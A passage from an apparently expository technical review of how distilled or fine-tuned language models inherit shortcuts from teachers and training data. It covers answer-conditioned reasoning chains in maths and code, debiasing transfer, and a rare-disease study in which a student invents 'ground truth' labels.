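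The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad label on each answer. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then 90% contamination, averaged over the three models.

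| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a certain word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
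| Questions on a document: the answer is in the last 70% of the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions on a document: the correct answer is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Instructions: answers use only three words | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Two other instruction tasks are uninformative because SFT scored zero on both at each dose, and the other methods never averaged more than about 13%.

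Most of the patterns hardly affected accuracy, even at 90%, but the models may still have learned them. A model can learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly, and in one of the sample questions, about when a motorcycle racer made his debut, the right answer is a date. Shuieh and colleagues measured the harm to accuracy, not how much the models relied on the patterns. The large drop came from a pattern that competes with the task, since a model that has learned to reply "no answer" cannot also give the answer. The larger model was not protected from this drop. With SFT, accuracy fell from 47% to 7% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 12% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

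DPO and KTO look more robust on this pattern, but the comparison is uneven because the SFT models trained on the data three times, at a learning rate four to seven times higher, while the others trained on it once. DPO may look stable partly because its training changed the model less. The experiment also had no uncontaminated condition, so the table doesn't show the effect of the first 10% of contamination.

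In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, prompting it to write text with gender or cultural biases. They mixed this text with real data, at 5% to 50% of the total, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. At every proportion, the model became more accurate at recognising men's professions from biographies and less accurate at recognising women's, which is consistent with inheriting the planted bias. In a hiring test, however, text from a neutral prompt without gender cues produced the largest disparities of all. Li and colleagues suggest that the neutral text lacked a balance of men and women. The neutral condition makes it clear that the planted bias cannot be the main cause of the disparities, at least in that test.

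### Does a teacher's resistance pass on?

If students can learn a shortcut from a teacher, they might also learn to resist one. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested this with eight debiasing methods, which are training procedures meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and with ordinary training for comparison. Several of the methods use a product of experts, which trains the main classifier together with a biased auxiliary one, much as in the UNMASK comparison. In one of them, the auxiliary classifier sees only the hypothesis $h$, while the main one sees the whole input $x$:

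$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid h)$$

The main classifier runs alone at test time. Other methods separate robust from spurious features in the model's internal representations or retrain only the last layer.

Cheng and colleagues applied the methods to two kinds of language model (BERT and T5) and two kinds of image model, each in five sizes. The smallest BERT has 2 layers and the largest 24, so all of these are small by current standards. For each method, they trained a teacher and two smaller models of the same size. Both smaller models used the method, but one of them, the student, also learned to match the teacher's soft targets. The language tasks were MultiNLI, with HANS as the challenge set, and spotting paraphrased questions, where word overlap also misleads. Their main measure, the "spurious gap", is accuracy on the ordinary test set minus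 accuracy on the challenge set. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

The students did worse than their teachers on both test sets, and they agreed with their teachers less on the challenge sets. The drop was smallest when student and teacher were close in size. A bigger teacher didn't reliably help. With ordinary training and the smallest student, moving up one teacher size widened the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Two product-of-experts debiasing methods behaved alike, while a debiasing method that separates internal features showed a different pattern and was sensitive to model size and random seed. Some students correctly answered challenge items that their teachers got wrong.

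This comparison confounds distillation with size, because the student is smaller than the teacher. The model of the student's size trained without a teacher is a better control. On the language tasks, the average challenge-set accuracy of the distilled and undistilled models differed by at most about a point. Distillation mostly raised accuracy on the ordinary test set, which widens the spurious gap even if the student does no worse on the challenge set. Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation may inject extra spurious correlations. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that the student mostly doesn't inherit the teacher's resistance and ends up about as robust as it would have been without a teacher.

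The training inputs probably explain much of this. A debiased teacher and a biased one give different answers mainly where the overlap heuristic fails. By McCoy and colleagues' count, only about one MultiNLI pair in 1,500 contradicts that heuristic. On nearly all the other pairs, both teachers give the student much the same targets.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, separates the effects of model size and distillation more cleanly, though with small networks that identify web services from encrypted traffic. He gave the models an extra input that matched the correct class in a chosen fraction of the training data and was random otherwise. He measured reliance on this input as the macro-F1 score (an average over classes, from 0 to 1) with the input set to the correct class, minus the score with it set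 to a wrong one.

| How often the extra input is reliable | Teacher | Small model, no teacher | Distilled small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

At 50% and 90%, the small models relied on the shortcut about twice as much as the teacher did, whether or not they were trained with a teacher. Before seeing the results, Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance, but it did not. He also used teachers that relied on the extra input to train students that never saw it. These students were as accurate as students of a clean teacher but slightly more overconfident, a side effect of the shortcut that they picked up from the soft targets.

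### Inside the students, and three remedies

Cheng and colleagues compared the student's internal activations with the teacher's, using a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. On ordinary test items, the student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's. On challenge items, the middle and late layers diverged. They then estimated each component's effect on the output. Attention heads, which move information between words, had a moderately positive effect in the teachers and a negative one in the distilled students. They attribute the reversal to distillation, but they also found negative effects in the models trained without a teacher, so size may again be the cause.

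They tried three remedies. The first is better training data for both teacher and student, with a filtered inference dataset for the text tasks and balanced groups for the images. The second is to distil in steps, from each model size to the next one down, so that teacher and student are always close in size. The third is to start the student from the teacher's weights, or from its first few layers if the student is smaller. The table gives the average differences in points, and lower values mean the models are more alike.

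| Comparison | Remedy | Ordinary test | Challenge set | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | None | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Teacher and student | Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Teacher and student | Distilling in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Teacher and student | Teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Without and with distillation | None | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Without and with distillation | Better data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
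| Without and with distillation | Distilling in steps | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Without and with distillation | Teacher's weights | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The reported changes in the spurious gap need some caution. The gap is the difference between the two accuracies, so a change in it cannot exceed the sum of the changes in both. In the teacher–student rows, it exceeds that sum by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they averaged. The ranking is still plausible. Better data helped most, but it removes the shortcut at its source, so it hardly passes on a teacher's resistance. Distilling in steps comes closer to doing that, but it left most of the gap in place.

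A teacher's confidence may also matter. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered. In that setting too, more robust teachers often fail to produce more robust students. They proved, for a two-layer network, that confident targets on examples the student cannot learn make the student memorise noise, while uncertain targets suppress this memorisation. This has not been tested for word overlap.

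### Matching more than the teacher's outputs

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied students that match the teacher's outputs. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, compared this approach with methods that also match the teacher's internal activations. Subtask distillation extracts a small specialised model from a large general one. In this study, the students classified five kinds of wading bird, and their teachers recognised a thousand kinds of object. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the training images, using a different digit for each bird, but made the digits random in the test images. The teachers had never learned to link the digits to the birds and scored at least 97% throughout, so any student that relied on the digits learned to do so from the images.

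Their own method, SubDistill, adds a loss at several pairs of layers:

$$\left\| V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^{\top}(a_T - \mu_T) \right\|^2$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the student's and teacher's activations for the same image, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are their averages. The matrix $U$ picks out the directions in the teacher's activations that matter most for telling the five birds apart, and $V$ rotates the student's activations to line up with them. The student then has to resemble the teacher in both its answer and the features that lead to it.

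| Teacher → student | Images with a digit | Outputs only | Three other layer-matching methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 91% | 91–92% | 94% |
| | 50% | 84% | 87–92% | 92% |
| | 100% | 46% | 52–62% | 86% |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 0% | 90% | 91% | 97% |
| | 50% | 63% | 63–75% | 93% |
| | 100% | 32% | 28–31% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 92% | 93–96% | 96% |
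| | 50% | 73% | 73–77% | 92% |
| | 100% | 24% | 24–29% | 58% |

With a digit in every image, the students that matched only outputs did little better in two of the three pairs than the 20% expected from guessing, despite an almost perfect teacher. The 50% rows understate the problem because half of their test images have no digit. If the MobileNet student kept its 90% accuracy on the images without digits, it got only about 35% of the rest right.

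Matching layers alone did not help much, since the three other methods also collapsed in the two harder pairs. SubDistill's choice of directions probably matters, though Chormai and colleagues did not test it separately from the rest of the method. They also covered parts of each image to see which ones affected the prediction, and found that the SubDistill students still relied on the bird, while students trained with two of the other methods relied mainly on the digit.

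Chormai and colleagues tuned all the methods on images with random digits, which a developer could do only if they already knew about the shortcut. SubDistill also needs the teacher's activations for every training image, so it cannot be used with a closed model that returns only text.

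## Mathematical reasoning written with the answer in view

The students in the word-overlap experiments learned from labels or from a teacher's probabilities. A student of mathematical reasoning usually learns from the teacher's whole chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. The correctness filter checks only the final answer. Developers sometimes show the teacher that answer so that it can write a plausible chain for problems it would otherwise get wrong. Training on such chains can make a student much worse at mathematics, even if every chain ends with the right answer.

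### Why developers show the teacher the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known version of this practice in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, write rationales for a set of questions. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on them and repeated the process with the improved model. With this loop alone, the model stops improving because it never trains on the problems it can't solve. For those problems, the researchers added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it, a step they called rationalization. They left the hint out of the training example, so the model learned to write the rationale from the question alone.

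In 2022, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday five-option questions, from 68.8% to 72.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, only rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, but there the hints added just 0.5% of the problems to the training data. GPT-J was a weak reasoner, so extra problems could improve it a lot without putting much existing skill at risk. Zelikman and colleagues noticed bad arguments among the rationales with correct answers, and left open how to filter them out. Some of these rationales merely stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it.

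### One change to the prompt

In July 2026, a team of researchers ran what they call the one-bit experiment, which isolated the effect of showing the teacher the answer. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open thinking model with eight billion parameters that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved the same problems under an answer-blind prompt and an answer-conditioned prompt, which added the correct answer and asked the model to reach it.

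The team sampled two chains per problem under each prompt and kept the first one with a correct final answer. They kept only the problems that had a correct chain under both prompts, which left 935 problems with one chain from each prompt. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned ones. Both copies saw only the question as input and trained with the same settings. The table gives their average accuracy over three training runs.

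| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels only | 92.6% | 72.5% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science and maths) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (a US school competition) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on the answer-blind chains left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned chains lowered it by 16 points. The drop took only about 20 updates, from one pass through 935 examples in batches of 48.

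The AIME result is somewhat uncertain because it covers only 60 problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of training methods that show the teacher extra information, warns that scores on a single year's 30 problems can vary by as much as 15 points between random seeds. The answer-blind student's AIME score varied between 65% and 75%, but the gap between the two students was 27 or 28 points in each of the three runs.

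Length doesn't explain the difference. The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, but another student trained on answer-blind chains cut to matching lengths scored 95.0% on MATH-500. The teacher, problems, filter and training settings were also the same, so the damage must come from what the answer-conditioned chains contain.

The teacher could solve all 935 problems unaided, whereas STaR shows the answer only for problems that the model got wrong. The team therefore also ran a STaR-like version, adding answer-conditioned chains for the problems the teacher had failed to a set of answer-blind chains. With 46% of the combined data answer-conditioned, Qwen3-8B scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% for the answer-blind chains alone. That 4-point drop is about half what it would be if the full penalty scaled with the share of answer-conditioned data. The extra problems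 may have helped somewhat, but not enough to offset the harm from showing the teacher their answers.

### What the correctness filter lets through

For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, an answer-blind teacher samples a chain $c$ from $P(c \mid q)$. After the correctness filter, the remaining chains have the distribution

$$P_{\text{kept}}(c) = \frac{P(c \mid q)\;\mathbb{1}[c \text{ ends in } a]}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid q)\;\mathbb{1}[c' \text{ ends in } a]}$$

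where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The filter doesn't change the relative frequencies of the remaining chains, so they are still chains that the model tends to write when it has only the question.

An answer-conditioned teacher sees both the question $q$ and the answer $a$, and samples a reasoning chain $c$ from $P(c \mid q, a)$. This distribution can favour chains that use the answer as a premise, which would be rare under $P(c \mid q)$. Those chains also end in $a$, so a filter that checks the final answer keeps them. A stricter check of the final answer would not help, because only the intermediate steps distinguish these chains from ones that derive $a$ from the question.

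The easiest sign to measure is how early the answer appears. The team defined the answer-first rate (AFR) as the share of chains that state the answer within the first 20% of their reasoning:

$$\text{AFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\text{position of the answer's first mention in } c_i}{\text{length of } c_i} \le 0.2\right]$$

The team counted early mentions of the answer in about 47% of the answer-conditioned chains and 26% of the answer-blind ones. Most of the early mentions in the answer-conditioned chains came within the first 5% of the text, where 42% of these chains gave the answer, compared with 13% of the answer-blind chains.

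The student trained on the answer-conditioned chains sometimes finishes its reasoning with a wrong answer and sometimes doesn't finish. On the problems that both students finished, it scored 7 to 10 points lower than the answer-blind student. In one run, it produced a complete chain with a readable answer for 458 of the 500 problems, compared with 496 for the answer-blind student. Each failure accounts for roughly half of the overall gap in scores. Raising the token limit doesn't close that gap, which was largest at about 8,000 tokens but still about 16 points at 32,000.

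The median answer-conditioned training chain has 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind ones. On MATH-500, however, the answer-conditioned student writes more, averaging 17,900 characters to the answer-blind student's 13,900, so it has not simply copied its teacher's brevity. A likely explanation is that the teacher could be brief because it knew the answer, while the student has to find the answer itself and has seen fewer examples of how to do so.

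### Does the early answer do the damage?

The team attributes the harm to asking the teacher to reason towards the answer, not to merely showing it the answer. They compared four instructions that all included the answer: the original request for reasoning that reaches it, two neutral wordings, and a "derive-first" instruction to work from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. The derive-first instruction removed about two thirds of the penalty. It also lowered the answer-first rate, though not to the answer-blind level, so the teacher probably still made some use of the answer.

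To test directly whether stating the answer early matters, the team split the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that state the answer in the first 20% and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each set. The two sets cover different problems, which might itself affect the scores, so the team also trained a control student for each set on the answer-blind chains for the same problems. The table gives the MATH-500 scores from one run.

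| Training problems | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned chain | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| 497 with a later answer, or none before the end | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The team's main measure was the difference in differences, which subtracts the effect of the problems from the effect of the chains:

$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2$$

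The average over three runs was 16.9 points. Chain length would predict the opposite result, because the early-answer chains are longer. The second row still shows a loss of 8.6 points, so answer-conditioned chains can do harm even when the answer comes late.

The team then edited the 438 early-answer chains, deleting from each the line that first states the answer, which made up about 1.4% of a typical chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost. Most of the harm therefore depended on that one line, and the rest of the chain was good enough to learn from.

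But an early answer isn't always harmful. Of the answer-blind chains for the same 438 problems, 49% also state the answer in the first 20%, yet the student trained on those chains scored 94.0%. These problems may be easier, letting the teacher solve them quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking the answer. In an answer-conditioned chain, the early answer can come straight from the prompt, with no derivation before it. A student that learns to state answers this way has to guess, because its own prompt doesn't contain the answer.

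### Forecasting the penalty before training

If early answers cause most of the harm, teachers that give more of them should do more harm. The team tested this on eight thinking models, each trained on its own chains. The second column shows how much seeing the answer raises a model's answer-first rate, which takes only a small sample of chains to measure. The other columns are MATH-500 scores, and the penalty is the answer-blind score minus the answer-conditioned one.

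| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
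| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The rise in answer-first rate and the accuracy penalty have a correlation of 0.96. A straight line fitted to the table has a slope of about 1.06, so each additional point of answer-first rate goes with about one lost point of accuracy. The team recorded predictions for four of the models before evaluating their students. The errors ranged from 0.2 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B to 5.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and all four predictions were too low.

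Eight models are a small sample, and five of them are Qwen models or were built on one. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Stronger models also tend to have larger penalties, perhaps because they have more accuracy to lose, but the relation remained strong (0.91) after the team controlled for accuracy before training. The team had to leave out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise (45.5 points), because both of its students ended up below 5% on MATH-500, mostly because they never stopped writing. The relation is therefore untested for teachers with a very large rise.

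DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also shows that training data can be poor even when the penalty is small. Its answer-blind student fell 12 points, from 77.8% to 65.8%. Something other than the answer in the prompt must have caused this loss, and it could have hidden a larger effect of answer-conditioning.

### Other students and other tasks

When a model trains on its own chains, the harm could depend on some match between teacher and student, so the team also trained students from other model families and of other sizes on the chains. They repeated the experiment with programming problems, where the "answer" is a reference solution and a program is correct if it passes the tests.

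| Teacher → student | Training chains | Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B → Qwen3-8B | maths | MATH-500 | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B → Qwen3-8B | maths | MATH-500 | 93.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B | maths | MATH-500 | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | code | MBPP+ | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | code | HumanEval+ | 72.8% | 63.6% |
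| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | maths | MMLU | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | maths | GPQA-Diamond | 37.6% | 40.2% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the harm comes from the text itself, because the teachers and the student come from different families. The result for the smaller student is much less certain, because its penalty was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs.

The programs in the training data had all passed their tests, a stricter filter than comparing only a final number, but this did not remove reasoning that copied from the reference solution. Within the first 20% of the reasoning, 13.0% of the answer-conditioned chains copied a fragment of the solution word for word, while 1.3% of the answer-blind chains contained one by coincidence. The MBPP+ penalty was positive in all three runs, but the HumanEval+ penalty was only 1.6 times its standard error, so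 it might be due to chance.

The two students don't differ reliably on the last two rows, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The team attributes this to the tests requiring little derivation. That is plausible for MMLU, where many questions test factual recall, but less so for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions often take several steps. The list of options might also help a student that struggles to reach an answer on its own. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

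### Does the student pick up the habit?

A drop in accuracy shows that the teacher's data harmed the student, but not that the student inherited the teacher's habit of stating the answer first. The team looked for the habit in the students' own MATH-500 chains by measuring when each chain first mentions its final answer. The answer-first rate was 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 48.7% for the answer-conditioned one. This 12.2-point gap looks like inheritance, and the answer-conditioned student had the higher rate in every run. However, much of the behaviour was present before training, when Qwen3-8B had a rate of 38.7%.

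The answer-conditioned student stated its final answer early more often than the answer-blind student, partly because it made more mistakes. It stated the answer early in 74% of its wrong solutions, compared with 45% of its correct ones. On the 390 problems that both students solved, the gap in early answers was 9.8 percentage points.

The rest depends heavily on the measure of position. The answer-conditioned student writes longer chains, so the answer has more room to appear in the first 20%, which averages about 3,600 characters, compared with 2,800 for the answer-blind student. Checking instead whether the answer appeared within a fixed number of characters shrank the gap on the matched problems to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

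There is only weak evidence that the student inherited the habit itself, but much stronger evidence that the teacher's data harmed the student. The teacher worked from an answer in its prompt, a shortcut the student cannot use at test time. The student can still learn to write as if it already knew the answer, which may lead to wrong guesses or endless reasoning more than to early answers.

### Missing doubt as another cause

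Kim, Luo and colleagues (March 2026) ran a similar experiment but reached a different explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave the teacher a full worked solution, including its chain of thought, instead of just the answer. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct chains, written either with or without the solution. The student trained on unguided chains scored 90.9% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained on solution-guided chains scored 65.5% and 20.2%.

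The guided chains were much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000. In a sample of 100 hard problems, the average number of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" per response fell from 183 to 9. Kim and colleagues argue that these words matter because they mark the points where a model is uncertain about a step and reconsiders it. A teacher that has read the solution has no reason to reconsider its steps, so its student doesn't learn to reconsider its own.

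To test this, they penalised the same words during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no solution in view. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with the informed teacher. This supports their explanation. However, they did not match the lengths of the two sets of 800 chains, so some of the large gap may come from training on much shorter text.

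Line deletion in the one-bit experiment restored most of the lost accuracy without adding a single "wait", so missing doubt can't easily explain the loss. The two experiments may have found different kinds of damage, since a teacher with a full solution can condense it, while a teacher with only a final answer has to invent the steps.

A teacher can also harm a student without writing any text. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own chains and used the teacher only to supply next-token probabilities as targets. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.2% on three sets of competition problems before training. Training with the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher raised this to 39.2%. When that teacher also had the solutions, the student fell to 35.0% and used "wait" about a third less often. The student had no teacher-written chain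 from which to copy an early answer, so this damage must have another cause.

Kaur and colleagues also varied how much of the solution the teacher sees. Showing it only the final answer did less damage than showing it a full solution, and models that don't reason at length were less affected than thinking models. They caution that the loss of words like "wait" accompanies the drop in accuracy but may not be its main cause.

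### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have the teacher write its reasoning chains without seeing the answer. With Qwen3-8B, training on these chains even beat training on the original reference data, which gave 90.8% on MATH-500. The drawback is that the teacher contributes nothing on problems it can't solve, which is the limitation that led to rationalization. This loss may be small for strong teachers, but a developer who wants to teach a model harder problems has to find another source of solutions.

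A developer who has to show the teacher the answer can use the derive-first instruction, which leaves about a third of the penalty without discarding any examples. The instruction seems to work less well when the teacher sees a complete solution. Kim and colleagues asked a teacher that had seen one to solve the problem from scratch, in detail, and to express its uncertainty. Its responses grew from about 1,900 to 3,100 tokens, far short of the 13,000 it wrote without seeing the solution, and the student's performance still fell.

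Finished data can also be repaired. In the one-bit experiment, dropping the early-answer chains removed almost half of the examples and left a loss of 8.6 points. Deleting the line that first gives the answer kept all the examples and worked better, but the student trained on that data still scored about 5 points below its answer-blind control. *CoTranslator* (2026) uses another model to rewrite a finished chain as more natural reasoning while preserving its conclusion. Its checklist for backward reasoning covers more than early answers, including whether a chain plugs in the known answer, uses it to guide the search, or only verifies it.

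A teacher can also learn from correct answers without having them in its prompt. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use questions and their answers to train a "soft prompt", a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the input. During distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student plus this soft prompt, and neither sees the answer to the current question. On four tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 56.2%, up from 21.2%, while a teacher with the answer in its prompt brought almost no improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning backward from the answer, because the soft prompt also gives the teacher knowledge that it can apply to new questions. The method also requires a separate soft prompt for each task.

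A compromise is to give the teacher some extra information but not the answer. Robert and Qader propose that extra information is safe if the student could work it out at test time. They cite a comparison in which a stronger teacher trained a weaker student. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints. However, someone has to write those hints, and if a model derives them from the reference solution, they could contain part of the answer.

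## Diagnostic rationales that leak the label

The mathematics experiments gave only weak evidence that students learn to state the answer early from their teachers, because the model often did so before training. A medical experiment gives much clearer evidence of inheritance. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a student using a teacher whose prompt contained both the patient's history and the diagnosis. The student's prompt contains only the history, but its reasoning often refers to a "ground truth", a phrase it learned from the teacher.

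### The experiment

The patient histories come from ZebraMap, a collection of published case reports on 1,727 rare diseases. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model. For each of 18,388 training cases, the teacher received the history and the correct diagnosis, along with an instruction not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end of its reasoning. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then learned to write the teacher's reasoning and diagnosis from the history alone.

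Singh and colleagues trained two copies of this student with the same settings. The unfiltered student learned from the rationales as the teacher wrote them. The filtered student learned from the same rationales after a text-matching rule deleted every statement of the form "ground truth is X".

The test set has 2,000 new cases, eight for each of 250 diseases that also occur in the training data. Every model saw only the history. A response counts as correct if its final diagnosis matches the disease's name or a synonym.

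| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training, no written reasoning | 6.9% | 5.4–8.3% |
| Unfiltered student | 17.2% | 14.7–19.8% |
| Filtered student | 19.6% | 17.0–22.3% |
| Teacher, without the diagnosis | 15.5% | 13.3–17.9% |

None of these models diagnoses well. A simple search program that copies the diagnosis from the most similarly worded training case gets 39% right. The comparisons between the models are more informative than their scores.

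Cases of the same disease tend to be easy or hard together, so the 2,000 results are not independent. Singh and colleagues put the correlation within a disease at 0.17 to 0.20. By the usual formula for clustered data, the test set is then worth only 830 to 910 independent cases for estimating one model's accuracy:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2000}{1 + (8-1)\rho}$$

They therefore used a permutation test that keeps the eight cases of each disease together. The test swaps two models' results for randomly chosen diseases, repeats this 50,000 times, and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. They also corrected for the number of comparisons. The filtered student beat the teacher by 4.0 points (p < 0.001) and the unfiltered student by 2.4 points (p = 0.015). The unfiltered student's 1.6-point lead over the teacher was not significant (p = 0.129).

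These tests account for the choice of test cases but not for randomness in training. Singh and colleagues trained each student once, so the 2.4-point gap between the students could shrink or vanish with another random seed.

### The invented label

The unfiltered student wrote a ground-truth phrase in 678 of its 2,000 responses (33.9%). In 604 of these (89.1%), the phrase named the wrong disease. In about 450 of those 604 (74.5%), the student then gave that disease as its final diagnosis. More than a fifth of all its diagnoses therefore repeated a wrong label it had generated itself.

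The filtered student wrote the phrase in 3 of 2,000 responses, and the teacher never wrote it when its prompt lacked the diagnosis. The two students differ only in the deleted text, so the unfiltered student must have learned the phrase from the teacher's data. The difference is far too large to be due to randomness in training. The true rate may be higher than 33.9%, because the count covers only one family of phrasings.

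Copying the named disease into the final diagnosis is a shortcut in the strict sense. It works on the training data because the phrase names the correct disease there. At test time the student has no label to copy, so it fills the phrase with a guess and then treats the guess as correct.

The next table groups the test cases by what the unfiltered student wrote and gives all three models' accuracy on each group.

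| Unfiltered student's reasoning | Cases | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ground-truth phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase with the correct disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.6% | 10.6% | 9.6% |

The cases in the last row are harder than those in the first, which may explain part of the 18-point fall between them that Singh and colleagues emphasise. The filtered student almost never writes the phrase, yet its accuracy falls too, by 11 points.

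On the 604 cases with a wrong label, the filtered student is 8 points ahead. Even this gap probably overstates the harm, since it covers only cases where the unfiltered student guessed wrong. Pooling all 678 cases with a phrase avoids selecting on the guess. The unfiltered student got 73 of them right (10.8%) and the filtered student 101 (14.9%), which suggests a loss of about 4 points where the phrase occurs.

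### What the filter changes

One training case describes an 18-year-old with mild weakness of the face and palate, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised blood marker of muscle damage. The teacher's prompt included the diagnosis, nemaline myopathy. The rationale described the findings as classic signs of that disease, then added "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" and said that this fitted the information. The filter deleted only that sentence.

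Across the test set, the filtered student got 47 more cases right than the unfiltered one. It gained 48 where the unfiltered student had invented a wrong label, lost 20 where the invented label was correct, and gained another 19 where the unfiltered student wrote no phrase.

Singh and colleagues warn against taking the loss of 20 cases as evidence that the deleted phrases had sometimes helped. They selected those 74 cases because the unfiltered student had guessed right, so almost any other model would do worse on them. The teacher's higher accuracy there also suggests that they are easier than average. A filter does have to treat all the phrases alike, since every label in the training data is correct and nothing marks the cases where a student would later guess wrong.

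Singh and colleagues also argue that filtering improved the student's reasoning on cases without the phrase, because only the filtered student significantly outperformed the teacher there. But this doesn't test the two students against each other, and the 1.4-point gap between them is weak evidence because it comes from single training runs.

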